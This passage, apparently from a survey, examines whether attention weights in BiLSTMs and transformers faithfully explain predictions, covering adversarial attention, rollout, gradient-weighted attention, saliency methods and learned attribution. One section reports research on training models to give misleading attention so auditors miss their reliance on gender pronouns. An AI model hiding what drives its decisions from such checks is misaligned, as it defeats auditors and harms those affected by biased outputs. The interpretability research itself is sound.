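The second objection was that "existence does not entail exclusivity", meaning that attention might provide one explanation without providing the only one. Jain and Wallace had partly anticipated both objections. They acknowledged that the attention layer might assign a low likelihood to the adversarial weights, and that a prediction might have several plausible explanations. In the latter case, they thought a model should highlight all of them.

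Others made stronger versions of the first objection. According to Bibal and colleagues, Ju and colleagues argued in 2021 that manipulating a model's weights is meaningless because the result is not a trained model. In *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten argued from the philosophy of science that attention layers over text cannot provide causal explanations. In Bibal and colleagues' summary, this is because one cannot isolate the link between the attention layer and the output from the rest of the model.

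The objection is persuasive against treating the adversarial weights as a rival explanation, since no model would ever have produced them. It is less persuasive against the shuffling test, which is a form of ablation. The usual worry about ablation is that the unusual state it creates disturbs the output. Surprisingly, shuffling the weights often left the output unchanged, which is harder to attribute to the unusual state.

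### Four tests of attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on six of the binary classification tasks, leaving out the drug-reaction tweets because some were no longer available.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first trained classifiers with uniform attention, which simply averages the hidden states. On AG News this gave an F1 of 0.960, against 0.964 with learned attention. The gap was also small on 20 Newsgroups (0.934 against 0.942) and SST (0.822 against 0.831), but larger on the diabetes data (0.706 against 0.775). They concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped the two news data sets. Dropping 20 Newsgroups matters because it had produced Jain and Wallace's lowest correlations.

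A model may use attention even when its task does not require it. When Tutek and Šnajder made the attention weights uniform in a 20 Newsgroups classifier that had been trained with attention, F1 fell by about 0.10. A network trained with uniform attention weights from the start can learn to do without attention, but that does not show what a network trained with attention relies on.

For the second test, they trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much attention varies in ordinary training. On SST, the weights were surprisingly stable. On the diabetes data, the models' weights already differed considerably for patients without the disease, so very different adversarial weights are less remarkable there. The words highlighted by one model may therefore reflect its starting values as much as the data.

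In the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter used a simpler network that processes each word alone, and made it combine its word vectors with fixed attention weights in both training and testing. They compared four sources of weights. One source was the adversarial models from the fourth test, which imitate a classifier's predictions while attending to different words.

| Weights given to the simple network (F1) | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
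|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversarial BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the original BiLSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. This is good evidence that the BiLSTM's weights are not arbitrary, since they helped a network with no access to context. The adversarial weights did much worse than the original ones on three data sets, and on SST and IMDb they did worse than uniform weights. On the anaemia data they did as well as the original ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out that the adversarial weights were closer to the original ones there, and that positive cases tend to contain a few telling words that are hard to replace.

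This test measures whether the weights fall on words that are useful for the task, not whether the BiLSTM used them. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human labels to evaluate faithfulness, because an explanation should also be able to account for a model's mistakes. The simple network is both trained and scored on such labels. The adversary's low scores are also ambiguous. If an adversarial BiLSTM moves the information from "waste" into the hidden state at "was" and then attends to "was", its weights correctly indicate the position it uses, but they would be useless to a network that has only the word "was" at that position.

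### Training a whole model to be the adversary

The fourth test answered Wiegreffe and Pinter's own objection to Jain and Wallace's search. They trained a complete second model, *a*, to match the predictions of the original model, *b*, while attending differently. For each text, training minimised

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

where λ sets how strongly the training rewards different attention. One set of parameters now had to produce the adversarial weights for every text.

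Models can be trained to make nearly the same predictions as the original with very different attention. On IMDb, an adversary trained only to imitate the original model's predictions had a mean JSD of 0.04 from its attention and a mean TVD of 0.011 from its predictions. With λ set to 0.001, JSD rose to 0.615, near the maximum, while TVD rose only to 0.022 and F1 stayed at about 0.905. On the diabetes data, attention was harder to change without hurting performance. F1 did not fall at a JSD of 0.41, but it fell from 0.78 to 0.69 at a JSD of 0.65.

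Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledged that most of these results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. They also showed that searching for alternative weights separately for each text exaggerates how easy it is, because Jain and Wallace's weights differed more from the original, for the same change in predictions, than any a trained model produced.

Tutek and Šnajder repeated this experiment but hesitated to draw conclusions from it. An adversary that must copy the original model's mistakes may have to learn the same patterns in the data, which limits how differently it can attend. When it does attend differently, JSD alone cannot distinguish a reasonable alternative from an absurd one, because shifting attention from "boring" to a synonym counts as much as shifting it to "the".

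### Training a model to hide what it uses

An adversary that attends to "was" would look suspicious to anyone who read its highlighted words. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, asked whether a model could give misleading weights that people would believe. They chose words that a model should not appear to rely on, such as gender pronouns, and added a penalty to training:

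$$\mathcal R=-\lambda\log\Big(1-\sum_{t\in I}\alpha_t\Big)$$

*I* is the set of positions that hold the chosen words. The penalty is zero when those words get no attention and grows without limit as their share approaches 1.

In their main example, a classifier reads a short biography and decides whether the person is a surgeon or another kind of physician. The researchers removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, so gender became a useful clue. In a second task, the model identified gender from biographies the researchers had labelled by pronoun. In a third, they added an unrelated Wikipedia sentence to each SST review and tried to hide the model's reliance on the review itself. In the last, the model predicted graduate admissions from reference letters, and the words to hide were the applicant's rank and percentile. The table gives results for the BiLSTM, with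 the share of attention on the chosen words in brackets.

| Task | Accuracy without the chosen words | Ordinary training | With the penalty (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or physician | 93.3% | 96.4% (50.3%) | 96.7% (below 0.01%) |
| Gender | 63.3% | 100% (96.8%) | 100% (below 0.000001%) |
| SST with added sentence | 49.1% | 76.9% (77.7%) | 61.0% (0.07%) |
| Reference letters | 74.7% | 77.5% (4.9%) | 74.2% (below 0.01%) |

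The gender task is the clearest case of deception. No model could reach 100% accuracy without the pronouns, yet the penalised model gave them practically no attention. For occupations, using gender improves accuracy by only about three percentage points, but the penalised model kept that gain. On the film reviews, the BiLSTM lost much of its accuracy, and Pruthi and colleagues thought it might be too small to classify accurately while avoiding the attention penalty. The result for reference letters does not show deception, because the penalised BiLSTM did no better than a model without the ranks and percentiles and so may have stopped using them.

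To find out how the information reached the output, they then set the attention on pronouns to exactly zero in the trained, penalised gender classifier. The BiLSTM still classified over 99% of texts correctly, because its recurrent connections had already carried the gender information to neighbouring hidden states. Accuracy fell to about 50% in a model that applied attention directly to word vectors. Training had enlarged that model's pronoun vectors until even a tiny attention weight was enough for it to rely on them.

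The same penalty worked on recurrent models that produce sequences. With λ at 0.1, it cut the share of attention that an English-to-German translation model placed on source words matching its output from 20.6% to 7.0%. The model's BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, fell only from 24.4 to 23.7. In some models trained on simpler copying and reversing tasks, attention fell one or two positions away from the correct word.

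Finally, three graduate students looked at highlighted biographies and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. They answered yes for 66% of the examples with ordinary attention and for none with manipulated attention. They also rated how well the highlights captured what drove the predictions, on a scale from 1 to 4. Ordinary attention averaged 3.00, manipulated attention 2.67 and Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary 1.00. That adversary usually put all its attention on one uninformative word, whereas manipulated attention still highlighted words like "medicine". Three participants are too few to estimate how often people would be misled by manipulated attention. The experiment also does not show which individual predictions depended on gender.

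Pruthi and colleagues avoid the objection that their weights are artificial, because their models compute and use them. Their experiments therefore support the conclusion that an auditor cannot rule out reliance on gender by checking the attention weights, at least when the developer has a motive to hide it. They do not show that ordinary training makes weights misleading. On the two gender-related tasks, the attention weights from ordinary training did reveal the model's reliance on gender.

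### Making attention harder to manipulate

Training a classifier does not specifically reward keeping the hidden state at "film" informative about the word "film". Tutek and Šnajder tried two ways to restore this link between hidden states and words. The first, called tying, penalises the squared distance between each hidden state and the vector of the word at that position. The second trains the network to predict randomly masked words from their context, alongside its main task.

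If tying stops information from spreading, shuffling the attention weights should lower F1 more than it does without tying. The table gives the classifiers' F1 before and after shuffling.

| Data set | Ordinary, before | Ordinary, after | Tied, before | Tied, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.842 | 0.792 | 0.835 | 0.655 |
| AG News | 0.959 | 0.920 | 0.950 | 0.804 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.909 | 0.768 | 0.914 | 0.482 |
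| IMDb | 0.883 | 0.749 | 0.871 | 0.438 |
| Anemia | 0.924 | 0.700 | 0.913 | 0.637 |

Tying reduced accuracy only slightly and made the predictions depend much more on the weights. The hidden states of neutral words also became more neutral. On AG News, an average hidden state in the tied model would give the correct class a probability of 0.62, down from 0.89. The estimated information that each hidden state shares with its own word roughly doubled on most data sets. These results support the view that contextual mixing caused much of the insensitivity found in 2019.

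Tutek and Šnajder's results are weaker evidence that the weights of a tied model are faithful, because a prediction can depend on the attention weights as a whole even if the most attended word is not the most important one. Tutek and Šnajder also describe faithful attention as attention that falls on words a human reader would consider relevant, which Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. They call their method "by no means" foolproof and note that most of the data sets lack human annotations of the relevant words.

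A small follow-up experiment suggests that the problem is worse in deeper models. Making the weights uniform after training lowered F1 on IMDb by 0.10 with one BiLSTM layer, 0.03 with two and 0.01 with three. Tying also helped less in the deeper IMDb models, although the pattern varied between data sets and the researchers warn against relying on it.

### Turning the adversary into a score

Amini and Kosseim (2022), in *How (Un)Faithful is Attention?*, turned the trained adversary into a single number, which they call AtteFa, short for attention faithfulness. They divide TVD and JSD by their maximum values, train an adversary to minimise the first minus the second, and compute

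$$\text{AtteFa}=\min\left(\frac{\text{TVD}/0.5}{\text{JSD}/0.693},\,1\right)$$

TVD has a maximum of 0.5 here because the classifier has a single output. A score near 0 means the adversary's attention was very different but its predictions were the same. Dividing by the maxima removes the need to choose λ, so a score requires only one training run.

BiLSTMs scored between 0.01 and 0.12 on the six real data sets, while networks that process each word alone scored between 0.19 and 0.44. The adversaries' accuracy differed even more. On IMDb, both kinds of adversary reached nearly the maximum JSD, but the BiLSTM kept an F1 of 0.89 while the simpler network fell to 0.16. These results agree with the correlation results and the tying experiments that attention is much easier to redirect when the encoder beneath it mixes information across words.

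Amini and Kosseim also built artificial texts from the filler word "something" and a chosen number of sentiment words. The simpler network scored 0.82 with one sentiment word per text, 0.51 with two, and almost 0 when three quarters of the words carried sentiment. They conclude that attention is less faithful when a text has more informative words.

An AtteFa of 0.5 can simply mean that the adversary failed, because any constant output gives a scaled TVD of about 0.5 when a confident classifier labels half the texts positive. In the texts with one or two sentiment words, the simpler network's adversaries had an F1 of either 0 or 0.66, about what a model gets by giving every text the same label, so they were no longer imitating its predictions. The score of 0.82 was higher because JSD reached only 0.39, not because the predictions were harder to imitate.

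The name AtteFa is also misleading, because the metric measures how easily a different set of weights could support the same predictions, which is not the same as faithfulness. Suppose every word in a text is positive and a network processes each word alone. The network could attend to any of the words and make the same prediction, so AtteFa would be near 0, even though the weights would correctly show which word supplied the evidence. Amini and Kosseim add that the method covers only binary classification and would not transfer properly to models with several attention heads, where an adversary could swap the heads' roles.

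### Does non-uniqueness refute faithfulness?

The non-uniqueness argument is that if very different weights are compatible with the same prediction, the original weights cannot be the reason for it. Jacovi and Goldberg found that the two 2019 papers rely on different premises here. Jain and Wallace's search within one model rests on the premise that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. The other paper's trained adversary relies more on the premise that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.

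Neither premise holds in general. Two classifiers can reach the same output in different ways. If a review contains both "boring" and "waste", one model may rely on the first word and another on the second. Their attention weights could differ completely, yet each set could accurately reflect how its own model works. A trained adversary therefore shows that nobody can infer a model's attention from its predictions, but not that the original model's weights are wrong.

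Shuffling the weights within one model comes closer to refuting attention as an explanation, because the hidden states stay the same. If the prediction also stays the same, the model would have made the same decision had it attended elsewhere. But this can happen for two reasons. The text may contain several words that each support the prediction, so the attended word may still have been a real cause. Or the encoder may have copied information from one word to many positions, so the highlighted word may have played no part in the prediction. Finding that other weights give the same prediction does not distinguish these cases. The stronger evidence against attention as an explanation comes from tests of the link between positions and words, such as Pruthi and colleagues' experiment with zero attention on pronouns and the contrast between encoders.

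Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, studied the positions separately from the words. For each text they ranked the hidden states by attention, and they estimated how much information the hidden states at each rank carried about the model's output. They measured the agreement between attention and information with a version of Kendall's τ that gives more weight to the top ranks. The average τ was 0.92 for BiLSTMs with the type of attention used in most of the 2019 experiments, and it fell by at most 0.09 in adversaries trained by Wiegreffe and Pinter's method. An original model and its adversary can therefore each attend to hidden states that are informative about their own outputs while highlighting different words. These are averages over whole data sets, so they do not show that the weights are right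 for any particular text. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that their analysis does not extend to the input words.

The answer also depends on the task. A 2019 study by Vashishth and colleagues, cited by Bibal and colleagues, found that attention behaves like a simple gate when a model classifies a single text, but that changing the attention weights seriously harms performance in translation and in tasks that compare two texts. Most of the dispute was about single texts, the setting least favourable to attention.

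Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that adversarial models exist and that this should give pause to anyone seeking "one true, faithful interpretation" in attention weights, but they maintained that attention could provide plausible explanations. In 2020 the two pairs of researchers together published *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, about models designed so that their explanations are faithful.

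Later work has mostly treated this as a question to test case by case. Kadem and Zheng argue that inspecting attention weights without intervening on the model cannot establish what caused an output. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026), which intervenes on detectors of fake speech, describes the 2019 claim as "refined rather than overturned". The weights of the same attention mechanism correlated with the measured effect of each input on one detection task (ρ = 0.62) but showed no significant correlation on another (ρ = −0.28), although they were numerically stable on both.

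## Do attention weights in transformers show which tokens a prediction depends on?

Raw attention weights are an unreliable guide to which tokens a transformer's prediction depends on, and averaging them over heads does not reliably fix this. The weights do contain useful information, and researchers can extract some of it by combining the weights with gradients or by learning from ablations which heads to trust.

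### Erasing the most-attended items

In the adversarial tests of 2019, researchers looked for different attention weights that would give the same prediction. Serrano and Smith (2019) tested attention more directly in *Is Attention Interpretable?* by removing the most-attended items from a trained classifier and counting how many they had to remove before its decision changed.

Serrano and Smith tested classifiers that sorted questions by topic or predicted a review's rating. None was a transformer. Some combined words into sentence vectors and applied a final attention layer to the sentences, while others applied a single attention layer to all the words. To erase an item, Serrano and Smith set its attention weight to zero and scaled up the other weights so that they again summed to 1. Without the rescaling, the weighted sum would shrink towards zero in a way that never happens in training.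 Everything before the attention layer stayed the same, so the experiment only tested whether the weights identified the hidden states that mattered, which is easier than identifying the words that mattered.

Serrano and Smith first erased a single item. In the sentence-level models with recurrent encoders, erasing the most-attended sentence usually affected the output more than erasing a random one. But it changed the decision for only about 9% to 14% of documents, even though the documents averaged between 4 and 16 sentences. They suggest this is because several sentences often support the same class.

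They then erased items in order of attention until the decision changed. Ideally, they would have compared the result with the smallest set of items whose removal changes the decision, but the number of possible sets doubles with every item, so they compared attention with three other orderings: a random ordering, one based on the gradient of the winning class's probability with respect to each attention weight, and one based on that gradient multiplied by the weight. The attention ordering was not the best if another ordering changes the decision with fewer erasures, but it may still be poor even if none of the three does.

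Erasing in order of attention weight often changed a model's decision with fewer erasures than random order, but ordering by gradients usually took fewer still. In ten of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient ordering needed fewer erasures than the attention ordering for more than half of the test documents. In all 16, it was the better ordering at least 1.6 times as often as attention was. Decisions changed after far fewer erasures when the encoder drew each hidden state only from neighbouring words than when a recurrent network spread information across the whole text. With no encoder, they changed even sooner, and attention did about as well as gradients or better.

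A little algebra shows what attention misses. In Tutek and Šnajder's formula, a two-class prediction depends on *S*, the attention-weighted average of a separate score *s_i* for each item. Erasing item *i* and rescaling the other weights changes *S* by

$$\Delta_i=\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\,(S-s_i)$$

Here is an example with invented numbers, in which *S* is 1.9.

| Item | Attention weight | Score *s_i* | *S* after erasing the item | Change |
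|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2 | 1.80 | −0.10 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.57 | −1.33 |
| C | 0.2 | −3 | 3.13 | +1.23 |

Item A has half the attention but has little effect on *S* because its score is close to the average. Item C lowered *S*. The attention weights show neither fact. Gradients are more informative because the gradient of *S* with respect to an item's weight is that item's score.

### What a weight leaves out in a transformer

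Serrano and Smith warned that their results might not apply to models with several heads and layers. Such models give further reasons to distrust a single attention weight.

One is that value vectors differ in size. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output for token *i* as

$$y_i=\sum_j\alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j)$$

where *f(x_j)* is the value vector of token *j* after multiplication by the head's output matrix. They propose measuring the length of each product, ‖α_ij f(x_j)‖, instead of the weight alone.

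Kobayashi and colleagues applied this to BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had found that BERT's attention heads often put heavy weight on the separator token that marks the end of a passage, yet changing those weights hardly affected its predictions. For separators, the correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69, so heavier weights tended to go with shorter vectors. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops and only −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, while attention weights were almost unrelated to how common a word was.

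The separator token in BERT acts as an attention sink. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so a head that needs to keep its output small puts most of its weight on a token with a tiny value vector. In large language models, the sink is usually the first token. Barbero and colleagues argued in 2025 that sinks are useful because they limit how much information the heads mix between tokens.

A sink can therefore affect a prediction without supplying much information. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to a sink with a zero value vector and 10% to everything else. If a researcher blocks attention to the sink, the remaining weights grow tenfold, and so does the head's output. A small value vector shows that the head copies little from the sink, but it doesn't show that the model would behave the same without the sink.

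Layers cause a different problem. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb should be singular to agree with "key". They measured each token's importance by replacing the token with a marker for an unknown word and recording the change in the prediction. They correlated these scores with the attention each token received from the classification token, an extra token whose final vector is used to make the prediction.

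The correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, between −0.11 and 0.10 in the next three, and 0.29 in the last. In the first layer, a weight on "key" is a weight on the vector for that word alone. By the last layer, the vector at each position contains information from many words. Residual connections also add each layer's output to the existing vectors, so a token keeps its earlier information even when no head attends to it.

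A large weight can also fall on a token that counts against the prediction. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) check for this by removing the part of the input that an explanation ranks highest and measuring the change in the probability of the predicted class. They count a violation if the explanation gave that part a positive score but the probability rises without it. They average the results over three ways of removing the part, because each creates a different kind of unusual input.

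Raw attention had violation rates of 28% on news articles, 31% on Yelp reviews and 40% on questions about images. If the top-ranked part were as likely to hinder a prediction as to help it, the rate would be 50%. The tests on text used recurrent and convolutional networks. Two of the four models that answered questions about images were transformers, and raw attention also had a rate of about 40% in one of them, LXMERT.

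These rates may overstate how misleading raw attention is, since the test counts a tiny rise in probability the same as a large one. But measures that ignore the direction of an effect can fail to detect violations. Liu and colleagues found that explanations scored about the same on four existing metrics whether they passed or failed the test.

### Tracing attention back to the input

Abnar and Zuidema's best-known remedy for mixing is attention rollout, which combines the weights from all layers. It averages the heads in each layer to get one attention matrix *W*, then adds the identity matrix *I* to represent the residual connection, which carries each token's vector forward unchanged. Halving the sum makes the rows add up to 1 again. Multiplying the matrices from the last layer to the first gives the rollout:

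$$\hat A^{(\ell)}=\tfrac12 W^{(\ell)}+\tfrac12 I,\qquad R=\hat A^{(L)}\hat A^{(L-1)}\cdots\hat A^{(1)}$$

Consider two layers and three tokens: a classification token, "dull" and "film". In layer 1, "film" gives 0.8 of its attention to "dull" and 0.2 to itself, while the other two attend only to themselves. In layer 2, the classification token gives 0.2 to "dull" and 0.8 to "film". With the tokens in that order, the adjusted weights are

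$$\hat A^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat A^{(2)}_{\text{class}}=(0.5,\;0.1,\;0.4)$$

*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) writes out this kind of calculation path by path. Information from "dull" can reach the classification token directly (0.1 × 1 = 0.10) or through the position of "film" (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16), for a total of 0.26. Information from "film" has one path, which contributes 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The remaining 0.50 stays with the classification token. The raw weights in layer 2 make "film" look four times as important as "dull", but rollout gives "dull" a slightly higher score.

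In the verb experiment, rollout through all six layers had a correlation of 0.71 with the importance scores, compared with 0.29 for the last layer's raw weights and 0.69 for the first layer's. Attention flow, a related method that treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes how much could flow from each input token, scored 0.70. On DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained here to classify film reviews, the correlations with gradients were only 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. The good results on verbs may therefore depend on a small model and a simple task.

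Rollout greatly simplifies the network, using neither the value vectors nor the feed-forward layers. Its formula does include residual connections, although Mondal and Jagtap (2026) say in *In Transformer We Trust?* that it ignores them. Its weakness is that it always gives them a share of one half, however large or small the attention output is compared with the vector it joins. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) cautions that "information flow" in rollout refers to its own matrices, not to how the hidden states change. Rollout also does not depend on the class being explained. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), which applies it to images, notes that it estimates each patch's contribution regardless of which class scores highest.

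Rollout also favours early tokens in language models where each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Suppose every token spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can attend to. After two layers, the third token's rollout is 0.32 for the first token and 0.24 for the second, even though every token that can attend to both gives them equal weight. The first token can attend only to itself, so any path that reaches it stays there, and its share approaches 1 as layers are added. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for this before using rollout on such models.

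### Adding vector lengths, gradients or relevance

Weighting attention by vector length corrects for sinks. Kobayashi and colleagues also used this method to extract word alignments from a German-to-English translation model. Earlier researchers had found the alignments from raw weights noisy. But a length is never negative, so it cannot show whether a token supports or opposes a prediction. Length-weighted attention did about as badly as raw attention in the violation test.

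Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient worked much better. Liu and colleagues also tried using only the gradient's size or only its sign. The table gives violation rates.

| Explanation | Yelp | AG News | Questions about images (VQA 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Attention × size of gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
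| Attention × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Violations fell sharply in the second row even though the size of a gradient doesn't indicate its direction, so part of the problem with raw attention is that it ranks the wrong tokens first. The sign also helps, and using both works best.

The chain rule explains why gradients correct more than vector lengths do. For a head whose output is the weighted sum above, the gradient of a class score *g* with respect to one attention weight gives

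$$\alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial\alpha_{ij}}=\alpha_{ij}\;\nabla_{y_i}g\cdot f(x_j)$$

The dot product measures how much the vector *f(x_j)* raises the class score, and is negative if the vector lowers it. It is near zero if the vector is tiny, as at a sink, or if the vector's direction doesn't affect the score.

In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) describe the sum of these products as a first-order approximation of the class score. They set negative gradients to zero, then average the products over all heads and layers. Their maps therefore show only support for a class, so a token that counts against the class looks the same as one with no effect.

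Multiplying attention weights by their gradients doesn't undo the mixing of information between tokens, because a late layer's weights still refer to positions whose vectors contain information from other tokens. A gradient also describes the effect of a very small change in a weight, so it may not predict the effect of removing a token, which is a large change. Liu and colleagues found that attention multiplied by gradients did worse on transformers than on simpler networks. In a separate experiment, they added layers to text classifiers, and violations increased for nearly every method.

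Relevance propagation instead works backwards from the output to the input tokens. It divides the output score among the inputs to the last layer, then divides each share among the inputs to the layer before, and so on. In the simplest rule, an input that supplied 80% of a sum gets 80% of the sum's relevance. More complicated operations need their own rules. According to Mondal and Jagtap, Chefer and colleagues developed a version for transformers that handles residual connections and non-linear steps and gives different results for different classes. In an image with two dogs, it can highlight the one that matches the predicted class, while rollout highlights both. This is good evidence that the map depends on the class, but the map is only plausible until someone tests whether the network used the highlighted pixels.

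### Should attention be replaced by saliency methods?

Bastings and Filippova argue that most people who use attention as an explanation would do better with input saliency methods, which score each input word's relevance to an output. These people usually want to know which input words mattered most for a prediction, and the intended reader is usually a developer who needs a faithful answer. Saliency methods are designed for this purpose. They generally follow the whole computation from the word vectors to the output, whereas an attention weight describes one step in the middle.

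Bastings and Filippova also reject the defence that attention is more convenient than gradients, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass. They find it ironic that researchers test attention by comparing it with gradients, because anyone who trusts gradients as the standard could use them instead of attention.

Saliency methods also have problems, some of which Bastings and Filippova acknowledge. Some methods give unintuitive results or break rules that seem reasonable, and there are many to choose from. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) compared five of them on a BiLSTM and on DistilBERT: LIME; integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a straight path from a neutral baseline input to the real one; DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a baseline; and two approximations of SHAP, which divides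 credit among inputs using a rule from game theory.

The table gives the range of mean Kendall's τ across data sets. It excludes the two pairs of saliency methods in which one method is built on the other. For DistilBERT, "attention" means rollout.

| Model and task | Attention against the saliency methods | Saliency methods against one another |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, single texts | 0.11 to 0.25 | 0.44 to 0.87 |
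| BiLSTM, pairs of texts | 0.01 to 0.32 | 0.16 to 0.50 |
| DistilBERT, single texts | 0.05 to 0.25 | 0.04 to 0.29 |
| DistilBERT, pairs of texts | 0.05 to 0.27 | 0.00 to 0.23 |

On DistilBERT, the saliency methods agreed with one another no better than they agreed with attention rollout. Even between the two approximations of SHAP, τ was at most 0.18. Low agreement is therefore no more a reason to reject attention here than to reject the saliency methods.

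In the first row, however, where a BiLSTM classified single texts, the saliency methods agreed fairly well with each other but less well with attention. This is consistent with Jain and Wallace's doubts about attention in that setting, which was the main one in the 2019 dispute. Agreement among the other methods doesn't prove them right, because they may share the same errors.

Neely and colleagues add that τ can be low even when two explanations look alike. In one film review, almost all the methods highlighted the word "technically", but their average τ was 0.01 because they ranked the less important words differently. Neely and colleagues also doubt that every prediction has a single ideal ranking. If two words each suffice for a prediction, a method could reasonably rank either one first.

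Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many such disagreements to assumptions that users rarely see. Integrated gradients results depend on the baseline, and LIME results depend on which altered texts count as close to the original. Two methods can therefore produce different results that are both correct, because they measure different things.

Neely and colleagues suggest replacing rank correlation with a check of whether explanations match human intuition, combined with other diagnostic tests. But that check measures plausibility, and a developer looking for a hidden flaw needs an explanation that can contradict intuition. Bastings and Filippova's argument is still a good reason to prefer methods that follow the whole computation, but it doesn't show which of those methods to use. A better test is to remove the tokens that a method ranks highest and measure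 how the output changes.

### Learning which heads to trust

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses ablation to train a method for interpreting attention weights. It starts from the observation that some heads are more useful than others. In one example, a language model answers a question about a kicker's shortest field goal and mentions three distances. One head attends to those three numbers in the source text, while two others attend to apparently unrelated words, so averaging the heads would obscure the useful one.

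Their method, AT2, learns one coefficient θ for each head. To score a source, which may be a token or a sentence, it computes

$$w_i=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,a_{\ell h}(i)$$

where *a_ℓh(i)* is the attention that head *h* in layer *ℓ* pays to source *i*, averaged over the tokens of the generated text. To fit the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed a random half of the sources, on average, by blocking all attention to them. They measured how probable the model's original response then was, and chose the coefficients so that the total score of the remaining sources tracked this probability as closely as possible. They used 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each, which means running the model about 64,000 times. After that, scoring a new response requires no further ablations.

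Removing random groups of sources also helps when sources are redundant. If two sentences contain the same fact and the model needs only one of them, leave-one-out ablation gives both a score of zero. With random removal, the model always has the fact when the first sentence is present, but only half the time when that sentence is removed. The same is true of the second sentence, so both get credit.

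Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They measured how much less probable the response became when they removed the five highest-scoring sources, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random ablations. AT2 did about as well as linear surrogates fitted separately to each response with many ablations, and consistently better than average attention or gradients. It succeeded even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as ones learned from the task itself, which suggests that the same heads are useful across tasks.

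This is good evidence that attention weights contain information about which tokens matter. The comparison with gradients is less decisive. The researchers used only the gradient's size, which measures sensitivity, as the baseline and did not test integrated gradients or the product of gradient and input. AT2 also had the advantage of being trained on the same kind of ablation that the tests used.

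The researchers tested AT2 by using it to choose which passages to keep before a model answered a question. This improved the answers more than using average attention did. The improvement makes AT2 useful, but it is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because removing distracting passages can help whether or not the model had relied on the ones that remain.

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to a model that reasons about images. For each stretch of generated text and each image region, it records each head's average attention, which gives 1,152 numbers for a model with 32 layers of 36 heads. It uses these numbers to predict what would happen if the model could not attend to the region. The training data come only from cases the model answered correctly, so accuracy on those cases would not guarantee good explanations of the model's mistakes.

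What a method learns also depends on its training target. In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) trained a small network, ExpNet, to predict which words a person would mark as justifying a label. For each token, ExpNet receives 24 attention weights from BERT's last layer: 12 from the classification token to that token, and 12 in the other direction. People supplied the training labels for hate speech, while a language model supplied most of those for film reviews and grammar. Mihaila always tested ExpNet on a task it had not been trained on.

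| Overlap with human-marked words (F1) | Film reviews | Grammar | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Raw attention | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| Best existing explanation method | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

ExpNet had the highest score on all three tasks. On the grammar task, though, marking words at random beat every existing method, so ExpNet's lead over those methods exaggerates its success there. The comparison also favoured ExpNet because it could vary how many words it marked in each text, while the existing methods had to mark a fixed number.

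More importantly, these scores measure plausibility. ExpNet learns to highlight the words people mark rather than the words that change BERT's prediction. If BERT had classified a hateful post based on a leftover header, ExpNet could still get a perfect score by highlighting the insult. AT2's training objective would at least favor highlighting the header, because removing it would change the output.

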